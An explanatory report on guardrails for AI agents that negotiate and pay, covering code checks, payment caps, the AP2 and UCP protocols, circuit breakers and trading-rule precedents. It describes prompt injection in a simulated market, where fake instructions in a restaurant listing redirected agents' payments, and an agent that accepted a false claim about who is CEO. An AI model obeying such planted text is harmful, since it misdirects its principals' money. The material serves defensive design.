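The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

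A seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. A person reviewing the deal before it closed would have the same difficulty, since $38 might be comfortably above the seller's minimum price. To catch a bad price, a reviewer needs a comparison, such as recent sales of similar items or a second agent's result.

Telling the agent to bargain aggressively didn't close the gap. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who did so paid no less.

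One agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interview before the market lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody could step in once trading began. Anthropic itself noted that agents shouldn't operate this way in the real world. A single question before the purchase would have prevented the duplicate purchase.

### Matching the guardrail to the failure

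| What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks a price limit | It pays $930 with a $900 ceiling | A check in code, outside the model |
| It miscalculates what a deal is worth | It pays $2,300 for stock that will bring in $2,160 | An automatic profit calculation on the full terms |
| It gives money away through another term | It replaces discounts with refunds | One floor for the whole deal, including later concessions |
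| It overpays within its budget | It pays $1,150 for a laptop listed at $1,000 | A ceiling no higher than the listed price |
| It settles too cheaply | It takes $801 from a buyer who would pay $900 | A higher acceptance threshold, a better model and a market price for comparison |
| It can't stop bargaining | It talks for 30 rounds after a final offer | A cap on rounds, followed by a handoff |
| It buys the wrong thing | It orders eggs for a café with no stove | A handoff for the first purchase of a new kind |
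| It obeys the wrong person | It accepts a false claim about who is CEO | Approvals only from accounts the system has verified |

Code that stops an agent from selling the laptop for $790 doesn't ensure that the agent finds the buyer who would pay $900. Raising the minimum price also turns away some willing buyers, so a seller whose agent settles for too little should improve the agent's bargaining before raising the minimum.

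Measuring how well an agent bargains is harder than counting its breaches, because the counterparty's limit stays hidden in a real deal. A firm can instead test its agent against simulated counterparties whose limits the firm has set, as in *TERMS-Bench*, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

The firm should also count the deals that its code blocks. If the agent tries to go below its floor in 0.3% of negotiations one month and 3% the next, the code has still stopped every bad sale. But the model may have changed, or a counterparty may have found a message that gets the agent to try this.

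## Where should a limit be enforced?

A principal can put a limit in four places: the model's instructions, ordinary code that checks each offer before it goes out, the card or other payment credential, and the seller's checkout. Suppose the agent buying the laptop has a $900 ceiling and is about to agree to $930. An instruction will probably stop it. Code will stop it if every offer has to pass through the check. A card capped at $900 will stop the payment but not the agreement. The checkout will stop the order only if the seller's system has a record of the ceiling and checks the order against it.

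| Where the limit is | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Most ordinary overspending, and some mistakes nobody listed in advance | A breach when the model miscalculates or a counterparty persuades it |
| Code that checks each offer | Any price or listed term outside the limits | Promises in wording the code can't interpret, or sent through another channel |
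| The payment credential | A payment above the cap or to a payee that isn't allowed | An agreement the agent has already made, or a bad price within the cap |
| The counterparty's checkout | An order that breaks limits the buyer has shared | A deal made elsewhere, or any breach the seller doesn't check for |

### Instructions and code

The freight experiment described earlier, from *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, used a typical instruction. The prompt gives the broker's model a minimum, maximum and target rate for each load and instructs it to settle as close to the minimum as possible. A note before each message gives the number of rounds left out of ten. Instructions can also include rules that are hard to write as a formula, such as not buying food the café can't cook.

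A model that knows its maximum price can reveal it, as some buyers' agents did with their budgets. If the firm keeps the maximum in the code and gives the model only the target, the model can't reveal the maximum. But the model will sometimes propose a price that the code rejects, and will have to try again.

Code sets the price for both the agent on Xianyu and the simulated counterparty in *TERMS-Bench*, but in *TERMS-Bench* it also decides whether to offer, accept or reject. A language model only writes the message, with instructions to state the price exactly and never change the decision. The model could fail to follow those instructions, so a real agent's code should also check the finished message and hold it back if it contains any other price.

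A second language model is a weaker checker than a fixed rule. In a small test in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), a model wrote five messages that each missed at least one requirement absent from its prompt. Another model, judging the messages from the same prompt, approved four of them. The test slightly favors fixed rules, because the judge wasn't told about the missing requirements, while anyone who writes a rule has to know what to look for. Still, the two models shared a blind spot, much as the shopkeeper and its AI manager did in Anthropic's shop.

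Code can also determine when agents should stop talking. In the same experiments, fixed rules detected stuck conversations at the third or fourth message, and a recovery step led to meetings in all five deadlocked cases.

Code can enforce a limit only on the channels it controls. If the agent also has its own email account, it can send "We accept $930" without any check. The firm should therefore give the agent only one route for sending messages and put the check on that route.

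### Why a payment cap can come too late

Suppose the agent does accept $930 by email, and then a card with a $900 cap declines the payment. The buyer hasn't lost any money yet, but the seller may have turned away someone else and may argue that the buyer owes the full price. (A later section covers who is bound.)

Long contracts cause a bigger problem. An agent with a limit of $5,000 per payment could sign a one-year software contract at $4,000 a month. Every payment would be within the limit, but the firm would have committed to spending $48,000.

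A payment cap can also cause a failure if it doesn't match the limit on offers. For example, the code might allow prices up to $900 before tax while the card allows only $900 in total. With 8% tax, a $900 laptop comes to $972, so the agent is allowed to agree to the deal but can't pay for it. Both limits should apply to the same total.

A payment cap does little to protect sellers, because an agent that sells the laptop for $790 is receiving money. The closest equivalent for a seller is a cap on refunds and credits.

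A payment cap is still worth having as a backstop, because it holds no matter what mistakes the agent makes, even if the agent's software has a bug.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

An ordinary card cap limits the amount spent and perhaps the type of merchant. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard created by Google, ties the limit to a particular purchase so the payment company and the merchant can both check it.

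AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, assembles the order and makes the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the checkout and verifies that the agent may buy these items.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment for an approved purchase.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment, after verifying that the credential is meant for this checkout.
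- The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves what the agent may do.

One company can play several roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model. In every role, the checks must run in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the conversation.

A mandate is a signed digital record of what the user has authorized. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much it may pay and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent chooses anything, and a closed mandate authorizes one exact purchase.

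In human-present mode, the user approves every purchase by signing the closed mandates after seeing the finished order. In autonomous mode, the user signs open mandates and leaves, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. This works as an auto-accept rule that other companies can verify.

According to AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, an older version handled purchases made while the user was away by having the user sign a description of the goal in ordinary language, and the merchant decided whether it could meet the request. The limits in version 0.2 are less expressive, but code can check them.

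### Buying headphones for under $150

Suppose a customer wants wireless headphones for under $150 and will be out all afternoon. The steps below follow the autonomous example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, but the products and prices here are invented.

1. The agent proposes limits: one of three named models, from either of two shops, for at most $150.
2. The trusted surface displays these limits, and the customer approves them with a fingerprint. This creates the open checkout and payment mandates, which contain the agent's public key and an expiry time.
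3. The customer leaves. The agent fills a cart at one of the shops, which returns a signed checkout for $139 plus $8 shipping, or $147 in total.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this checkout. Both contain a hash of it, so neither will work for a different order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the customer's wallet. The wallet verifies the signatures, the shop and the amount, then returns a payment token for this purchase.
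6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop verifies that the product is on the customer's list and that the cart hasn't changed, then starts the payment.
7. The payment processor verifies the payment mandate again and takes the $147. The agent gets one receipt from the shop and another from the processor.

If the customer had stayed, they would have approved the finished $147 order instead of a set of limits. AP2 gives a sample confirmation screen for this mode, on which the user approves the purchase of one adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. It also notes that an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose when the user is present.

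If shipping costs $16, the total comes to $155, and the wallet should refuse because the cap applies to the whole payment. It could return an "unresolved_constraint" error, which can bring the customer back to approve the finished order and so works as a forced handoff, or an "invalid_mandate" error, which ends the attempt. The definitions don't make fully clear which error fits an order whose only problem is that it exceeds the cap, so two wallets might treat the same $155 order differently.

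AP2's documentation recommends giving each mandate the shortest expiry that leaves the agent time to finish. Its sample mandates last one hour. An agent waiting for a price to drop might need weeks, and by then the customer may have bought the item elsewhere. The documentation therefore recommends giving users a way to manage their active mandates.

The agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Without this rule, an agent that got no reply from the first shop could take the same mandate to the second, and the customer might end up with two pairs of headphones for nearly $300. The drawback is that a shop that never replies can hold up the purchase, presumably until the mandate expires.

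This rule is weak because it depends on the agent's own software to follow it. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. AP2 suggests having deterministic code check each closed mandate before signing it, which would keep the language model from using the signing key freely.

### What a mandate can limit

Version 0.2 defines two types of constraint for open checkout mandates and eight for open payment mandates:

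| Mandate | Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Where the agent may shop |
| Checkout | Line items | Which products it may buy, and how many |
| Payment | Amount range | The smallest and largest payment |
| Payment | Budget | The total of repeated payments |
| Payment | Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate |
| Payment | Allowed payees | Who may receive the money |
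| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | Which card or account it may use |
| Payment | Allowed payment initiation service providers | Which firms may start a payment from the user's account |
| Payment | Execution date | When the payment may happen |
| Payment | Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to |

The line-items constraint matches products by their ID, so a request for "any good wireless headphones" has to become a list of specific models before the customer signs. None of the ten existing constraints covers warranties, return rights or delivery dates. Developers can define new constraints, but a verifier has to reject any constraint it doesn't recognize. A customer who adds a minimum return period can therefore shop only where the merchant's software supports that constraint.

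Developers also need to check the units of a limit. AP2 defines its amount range constraint in cents, so $150 is written as 15000, but its example of that constraint shows a maximum of 100.50. The budget constraint has no stated unit, and its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. A developer who enters 15000 as the budget, meaning $150, might authorize $15,000.

A cap on the total is also hard to apply while the agent is still choosing. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, scanned the public pages of 330 online merchants and could work out the full price, including tax and fees, at only 18. One resort, for example, included a mandatory charge in its nightly rate but did not mention tax. The researchers' company has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, and the scan stopped before the cart, where many shops add these costs. An agent may therefore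 not see a reliable total until checkout, after it has spent time comparing shops on incomplete prices.

AP2 is not yet a finished standard. In April 2026, Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys (Biometric Update, *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*). The alliance's Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop it (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). Mastercard contributed a companion design called Verifiable Intent, which records what the user approved. Version 0.2 of AP2, which added autonomous payments, still has a pre-release number (The Paypers, *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*).

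Card companies are working on the same problem separately. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for feedback on a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized. Until they do, a bank can enforce its own cap on a card but usually can't tell that the customer wanted only headphones.

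### When the merchant asks for the buyer

The merchant can also stop an order and ask for a person. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard for checkouts between shopping software and merchants. A checkout starts as "incomplete" and becomes "ready_for_complete" when the software can place the order. If the merchant needs the buyer to step in, it sets the status to "requires_escalation" and provides a link where the buyer can continue.

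UCP's *Checkout Capability* distinguishes two reasons for this handoff. Buyer input means the order is incomplete because the merchant needs information the software cannot send, such as a choice of delivery window. Buyer review means the order is complete but a policy or regulation requires the buyer's authorization. Its example message is "Orders over $500 require additional verification."

In the specification's example, an order has three problems: a badly formatted phone number, a missing delivery window and a total over $500. The software should correct the phone number itself, then send the buyer to the merchant's page for the other two, so that the buyer has to step in only once.

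The $500 figure is one merchant's rule in an example, and every merchant can choose its own. A merchant's threshold can't replace the buyer's. The merchant probably sets it to reduce fraud and disputed payments, so it needn't match what the buyer wants. At a shop with the $500 rule, an agent buying the laptop for $850 would have to bring in the buyer even though it has authority to spend $900. If an agent wrongly spent $480 on headphones, the purchase would go through without review.

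Some handoffs are unrelated to price. If a merchant requires buyers to see a safety or allergen notice next to a product, and the shopping software can't display it properly, the software has to send the buyer to the merchant's page. More broadly, UCP requires the user to finalize the purchase manually unless the checkout supports AP2 mandates.

### Layers of authority in a company

A company needs to know who authorized the agent as well as how much the agent may spend. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a system for this from their company, ChainIT. Their example is hypothetical, and they don't report any tests.

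Jane, the finance director at Acme Corp, may approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, but anything above $25,000 needs a second approver. She authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can't pass this authority on to another agent. It may prepare larger payments, but people have to approve them.

| Payment | Who decides |
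|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 to an approved cloud vendor, within the monthly $25,000 | The agent |
| Up to $25,000, if it is outside the agent's authority | Jane |
| $25,000 to $100,000 | Jane and a second approver |

The two $25,000 figures are unrelated. One is the agent's cumulative cap, and the other is the size at which a single payment needs a second person.

When a routine invoice for $3,800 arrives, the agent proposes the payment but never gets unrestricted access to the bank account. Code checks the payment against the agent's authority, reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance and issues a credential that works once, for this exact payment. The software that sends the money recalculates the payment's hash before using the credential.

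Later, two $4,000 requests arrive at the same moment, with $5,000 left for the month. If both read the balance before either payment went through, both would pass and the agent would overspend by $3,000. The system instead reserves money for one request at a time, so the first succeeds and the second fails. (The next section takes up limits on totals and speed.)

Then the agent proposes paying $50,000, ten times its limit, to a new vendor that isn't on its list. The system verifies the vendor's details, provisionally reserves the money and asks Jane and the second approver to approve the same hash. After both approve, it checks everything again before paying. The agent's own limits stay the same, so its next $6,000 proposal will also need Jane's approval.

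In another example, Jane sends $60,000 to a long-standing supplier herself. If someone changed the supplier's bank account after the first approval, the hash would no longer match, so the approval wouldn't count. A firm can use this safeguard whether a person or an agent starts the payment.

These controls mostly limit payments, so Acme would still need a separate limit on what the agent can agree to. The one-year contract at $4,000 a month would fit within both of the agent's limits if the vendor were on the approved list.

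### What a valid signature proves

The main objection to all these systems is that a purchase can pass every check and still be bad. Suppose the $147 headphones sell for $90 elsewhere. The signatures are still valid, the shop is on the list and the total is under the cap. The mandate proves that the customer authorized a purchase like this, but not that the agent chose well or that nobody misled it.

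AP2's design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent misleading text from steering an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and tries to limit the damage. With the customer's mandate, the worst outcome should be overpaying, up to $150, for one of three products the customer wanted. That is much better than giving a misled agent an unrestricted card. But the protection depends on the limits the customer signs. A signed mandate for $2,000 at any shop would be just as valid, and the signature is valid even if the customer approved the limits without reading them.

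A merchant's signature has similar limits. It shows that the merchant committed to certain terms, so the merchant can't later deny offering them. But as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, it doesn't make those terms true or show that the cart matched what the person asked for.

Human approvers can also be wrong. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop an authorized person who is mistaken about an invoice, or colleagues who collude. Jane and the second approver could both sign for the $50,000 without noticing that the vendor charges twice the market price. If each has a 40% chance of catching the problem and they review it independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will catch it. If the second approver relies on Jane's signature, the chance stays at 40%.

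Some purchases create risks after the payment. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) imagine an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a server with read-only access. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the server comes with administrator access. A firm that lets agents buy software or accounts needs to check what a purchase lets the agent do before the agent can use it. A refund wouldn't solve the problem unless the provider also withdrew the access.

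### What the protocols leave out about haggling

These protocols mostly apply once the parties have a price. AP2 leaves communication between the shopping agent and the merchant to other standards. UCP has no checkout status for a counteroffer. Its closest equivalent to bargaining is a claim to a discount, such as a student rate, which the merchant has to verify before completing the sale. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a similar standard created with OpenAI and Meta, covers carts, checkout, payment, login and order tracking, but lists no component for negotiating prices.

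Agents that haggle therefore need their own rules for making, withdrawing and accepting offers. They can still use AP2 after they agree on a price. Once they settle on $850 for the laptop, the seller can put that price in a signed checkout, and the buyer's side can verify it against the mandate. Both principals should say at the start that nothing in the chat is binding before that checkout, as in Cognizant's travel-booking demonstration.

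AP2's constraints protect the buyer, and it has no matching mandate for a seller's discount floor. But the merchant has to sign every checkout, so the seller can enforce a floor at that step. If the code that holds the signing key rejects any laptop checkout below $800, the seller's agent can't complete a sale through AP2 at a lower price, even if it agrees to one in the chat.

The protocols also do little to keep the buyer's limit secret. The seller's payment processor sees the cap in the payment mandate, and a seller may be its own processor. The price is already agreed by then, so the seller can't use the cap in that sale. But a seller that sees a $900 cap on an $850 purchase may hold out for a higher price next time. The buyer can avoid this by negotiating first and then signing a closed mandate for exactly $850, but someone has to be present to sign it.

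Many business deals don't go through a checkout. Two firms agree on terms by email, and the invoice arrives a month later. For those deals, checking each outgoing message is the last chance to enforce a limit before the firm is committed.

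## What can stop losses when deals close faster than people can react?

Checking every message keeps each deal within its limits, but the deals can still add up to a large loss. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent normally buys about 100 parts a day at $250 each. One afternoon its stock records stop updating, and the agent starts reordering 40 times a minute. Every price is normal and every supplier is on the approved list. But the firm doesn't need the parts, and it will lose an average of $25 on each one when it resells them. If people take 15 minutes to notice the problem and stop the agent, the loss is

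40 × 25 × 15 = $15,000

A price ceiling can reduce only the $25 loss per deal, and here it doesn't. The single-deal handoff formula doesn't help either, because a $25 loss is too small to justify a $12 review unless the purchase is very likely to be wrong. The firm needs to limit the other two numbers, how fast deals close and how long they can continue.

### Caps, rate limits and circuit breakers

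With a cumulative cap of $50,000 in any 24 hours, twice its normal spending, the agent has to stop after 200 purchases. The loss is then at most $5,000, or $50,000 if nobody will take the parts at any price. If the cap reset at midnight instead, a fault that began at 11:55 p.m. could use up one day's allowance and then the next.

A rate limit caps the number of deals per minute. At four purchases a minute, the same fault costs $1,500 in 15 minutes, but the loss keeps growing until somebody acts.

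A circuit breaker halts the agent when losses, volume or prices move outside set bounds. Suppose it trips after 20 purchases in ten minutes, but the software takes another 30 seconds to shut the agent down. The agent makes 20 more purchases in that time, for 40 in all, and the firm loses $1,000.

| Control | Loss if people notice after 15 minutes | Loss if they notice after 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
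| None | $15,000 | $840,000 |
| Four purchases a minute | $1,500 | $84,000 |
| $50,000 in any 24 hours | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Halt after 20 purchases in ten minutes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The controls work better together. With both the rate limit and the breaker, the agent makes about 22 purchases and loses $550.

A breaker can only catch faults that affect what it measures. One triggered by losses would have missed this fault, because the firm's software values each part at the price paid, so a purchase never shows up as a loss. A breaker that counts purchases works because the count doesn't depend on the faulty records.

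### What false alarms cost

If the breaker halts the purchasing agent by mistake for half an hour, it delays about six purchases, which the firm can tolerate. False alarms are a much bigger problem for an agent that is always busy.

Suppose a large retailer's agent sells 40 laptops a minute, day and night, for an average of $880. Bad market data then makes it accept an average of $855. The loss is again $1,000 a minute, but the number of sales is normal, so neither a cap nor a rate limit will catch it. The retailer needs a breaker that trips when the average price falls below $870.

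Individual prices vary, with a standard deviation of $60, so a short run of sales can average less than $870 by chance. A longer period gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fault:

| How often the software checks the average | Average loss before it trips | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | $900 | about 6,300 |
| Every 5 minutes | $4,500 | about 80 |
| Every 10 minutes | $9,000 | about 2 |

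If each false alarm costs $2,000 and a real fault occurs once a month, only the slowest breaker saves money. It costs about $12,700 a month in total, compared with $15,000 for waiting until people notice the fault.

The retailer would also do better to switch the agent to a fixed price of $880 while someone checks the data than to halt sales. A laptop sold for $855 still brings in $55 more than the $800 floor, so a halt would cost more than the fault. A halt makes sense when the faulty deals are worse than no deals, as they were for the purchasing agent.

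### A $23 million book and a penny sale

In 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print reference work. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

Each of the two sellers had a program that set its price from the other's. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) identifies them as profnath and bordeebook. Profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, which kept it slightly cheaper. Bordeebook charged 1.27059 times profnath's. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the price by

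0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book costs over $23 million after 52 rounds. The price peaked on April 18, when someone at profnath noticed and cut profnath's price to $106.23, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. Bordeebook's program then automatically lowered its price to $134.97. The prices could start climbing again unless someone also changed the multipliers.

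A maximum asking price in either program would have stopped the prices from climbing, while a price floor would have had no effect. If bordeebook's program had stopped at $200, profnath's would have settled at $199.66. Sellers rarely think to set a maximum because they worry about selling too cheaply. These sellers probably lost only the chance to sell the book at a sensible price.

Prices can also spiral downward, which costs sellers more. If two programs take turns undercutting each other by 1% every second, the price of a $100 item falls to a penny in just over 15 minutes.

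On Friday, December 12, 2014, the prices of many products on Amazon's UK site fell to a penny. Their sellers used RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell for* (2014) describes the fault as a self-reinforcing loop and puts some sellers' losses at up to $30,000. The fault lasted from 7 to 8 p.m., according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Bold (2014) reported that restoring the right prices took a few more hours.

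Amazon said it canceled the "vast majority" of the purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). But some goods had already left the warehouse. The owner of one video-game retailer told Channel 4 News that the company had shipped £10,990.78 worth of them.

A minimum price for each product would have prevented the penny sales, but only if something other than the repricing tool enforced it. A minimum stored in the tool could have failed along with the rest of it. A cap on units sold would have limited the losses even without a minimum price. If a seller normally sells ten copies of a game in an evening and the listing closes after 40, the seller can sell at most 40 copies at the wrong price.

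Another option is to pause any listing whose price changes too much in a day. A 30% limit would have caught the penny sale at once. But if each round took a day, it would have missed the book, whose price rose by only about 27% a round. The rule should therefore also compare the price with last month's.

### What happened in financial markets

Stock and futures traders faced these problems earlier and on a much larger scale. On May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

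Regulators traced the fall to one investor's program, which was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index. It sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Tying the rate to volume meant the program sold faster as panic increased trading. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If volume then doubled, it would sell 9,000. A rate limit has to be a fixed number, or at least have a fixed maximum.

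At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but five seconds is too short for people to work out what is wrong, so a pause may help by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual securities.

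Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million on trades that its software made in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that no longer tracked how much it had traded. That program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The loss averaged about $115 a trade, small enough to pass most checks on a single order.

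Knight had several chances to stop the unwanted orders. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software sending the orders. Staff could see the positions growing, but their screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

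Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old program there too. With losses averaging $10 million a minute, they should have disconnected the system before looking for the cause. A firm with a purchasing agent should decide in advance who may shut the agent down, and that person shouldn't need to know what is wrong before doing so.

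### The rules that finance wrote

Regulators had adopted a rule in 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. Brokers must also reject orders that look like duplicates or that exceed price or size limits, either individually or over a short period. The broker must control these checks itself. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, partly because its limits didn't account for orders it had sent but not yet completed. A purchasing agent's cap also needs to count open offers, since they could still be accepted.

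The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a kill function that lets a trading firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, though it can't reverse completed trades. The regulation also requires limits on the price, value and size of each order and on the number of messages. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must shut itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring software must raise alerts within five seconds.

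These rules don't work if the firm sets its limits badly. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The system had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock but none for the total, so an order for 200 stocks, each just under the limit, could have reached almost $400 billion. Citigroup's New York desk already had a limit on the total, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

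The order produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed 18 at a time. The trader overrode 646 of them without reading them all, which the system allowed. The FCA found that controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares. Two monitoring teams failed to alert the trader, who noticed the mistake about 15 minutes after entering the order.

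A warning that the user can dismiss is an approval request, and has the same problems when reviewers are tired. Such a warning is reasonable for an unusual price, but the system should block a purchase whose total is far beyond anything the firm has ever bought. The 2026 findings in *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still include firms that rely on several separate controls without considering them together. *Market Access Rule* also recommends that temporary limit increases expire automatically. A shop that raises its agent's cap for Black Friday should do the same, so that the higher cap isn't still in place in January.

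### Canceling orders without an exchange

One big advantage commerce has over financial markets is that goods take time to ship. Amazon could cancel most of the penny orders because the goods were still in the warehouse.

Purchasing by AI agents also has two disadvantages compared with trading on an exchange. First, an exchange can pause everyone's trading at once, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires EU trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second. Amazon or eBay could do something similar on its own site, but no outside party can pause a firm that buys from 500 suppliers by email, so the firm needs its own circuit breaker on the one route its agents may use. Second, a refurbished laptop or a cleaning contract may not have a current market price to compare an order with, as a share does.

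These differences affect when people should step in. Reviewing all 100 of the purchasing agent's usual daily purchases, at $12 per review, would cost $1,200 a day. The reviews would stop a runaway agent, because it couldn't buy faster than people approved, but a month of them would cost more than the $15,000 fault. For the retailer selling 40 laptops a minute, 18-minute reviews would require 720 people working at once.

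Supervising the agent as it works is cheaper. If an alert arrives within five seconds and someone stops the purchasing agent within another minute, the loss is about $1,100. But someone with the authority to stop the agent has to be on call whenever it is running.

Reviewing deals afterwards works if the firm can still undo them. Suppose its suppliers agree to hold every order for an hour before shipping. If someone finds the fault after 15 minutes, the firm can cancel all 600 orders for $1,200, at $2 each for the paperwork. If the parts have already arrived, returning them at $30 each would cost $18,000, which is more than the firm would lose by reselling them. The right to cancel before shipping is therefore worth much more than the right to return goods later.

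Suppliers may charge for that right. If they add 0.5% to every price, the firm pays an extra $125 a day, or about $2,600 in a month of 21 working days. That is a good deal if a fault like this happens every month, but a poor one if it happens once a year and a breaker would have stopped it anyway. The hold is also useless for a broken pump that the factory needs today. (The next section covers when the law lets a party cancel a deal made by mistake.)

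A firm can require human approval for the few purchases that are hard to reverse, use a circuit breaker for the rest, and briefly hold orders that look unusual.

### When many agents make the same mistake

A firm that runs 50 agents, each with a $5,000 daily cap, can still spend $250,000 in a day. Suppose 100 agents each have a 2% chance of failing on any day, and each failure costs $1,000. The average loss is $2,000 a day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, ten or more agents will fail on the same day less than once in 20,000 days. But if all 100 run on the same model and fail together for the same reason, the firm loses $100,000 on one day in 50. The firm therefore needs a cap on its agents' combined spending.

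Different firms' agents can share a weakness too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, talked to the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. Every model they tested strongly favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely choosing the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time.

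These rates don't show how much money the habit lost. A price ceiling won't prevent such losses, and neither will a circuit breaker, because it responds to changes and an agent with this habit overpays every day. Requiring the agent to wait for three offers, or for a fixed time, would address the habit directly and give businesses less reason to compete on speed instead of price.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many appeared in the results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to more unsuitable businesses brings in poor early offers, which the agents then accept.

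Dishonest sellers can exploit a shared weakness on a large scale. In some tests, a restaurant's description contained fake instructions to customers' agents, such as a warning that its rivals had closed because of food poisoning. Such attacks often redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the agents used GPT-4o or either of two small open models. They almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But copies of a model share weaknesses, as in Anthropic's shop, so one product description could mislead thousands of buyers before anyone notices.

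### How floors can keep prices high

Agents can also raise prices for everyone without making a mistake. Suppose two shops sell the same laptop, which costs each of them $740. Forty customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices match. Both shops have set their agents' minimum price at $860, so the agents undercut each other until they reach it. Each shop then sells 20 laptops and earns $2,400 a day.

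If one shop lowers its floor and charges $840, it sells all 40 and earns $4,000 a day until its rival matches the price. After that, each earns $2,000 a day. If the rival takes a week to respond, the price cut gains the shop $11,200 before it starts to cost $400 a day. If the rival's software responds within a minute, the cut gains about a dollar. Neither shop then has much reason to lower its floor, even though they have never discussed prices. A pricing service that recommends the same floor to both would make a price cut even less likely.

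Language models may reach high prices on their own. Bansal and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, as one of the studies that demonstrated collusion between agents.

Haggling in private could help buyers here. The rival's software can match a public price of $840 within a minute, but it has no access to offers made in a private chat. A shop that offers one customer $840 this way wins the sale, so it has a reason to discount again. This works only if the shop lets its agent go below $860.

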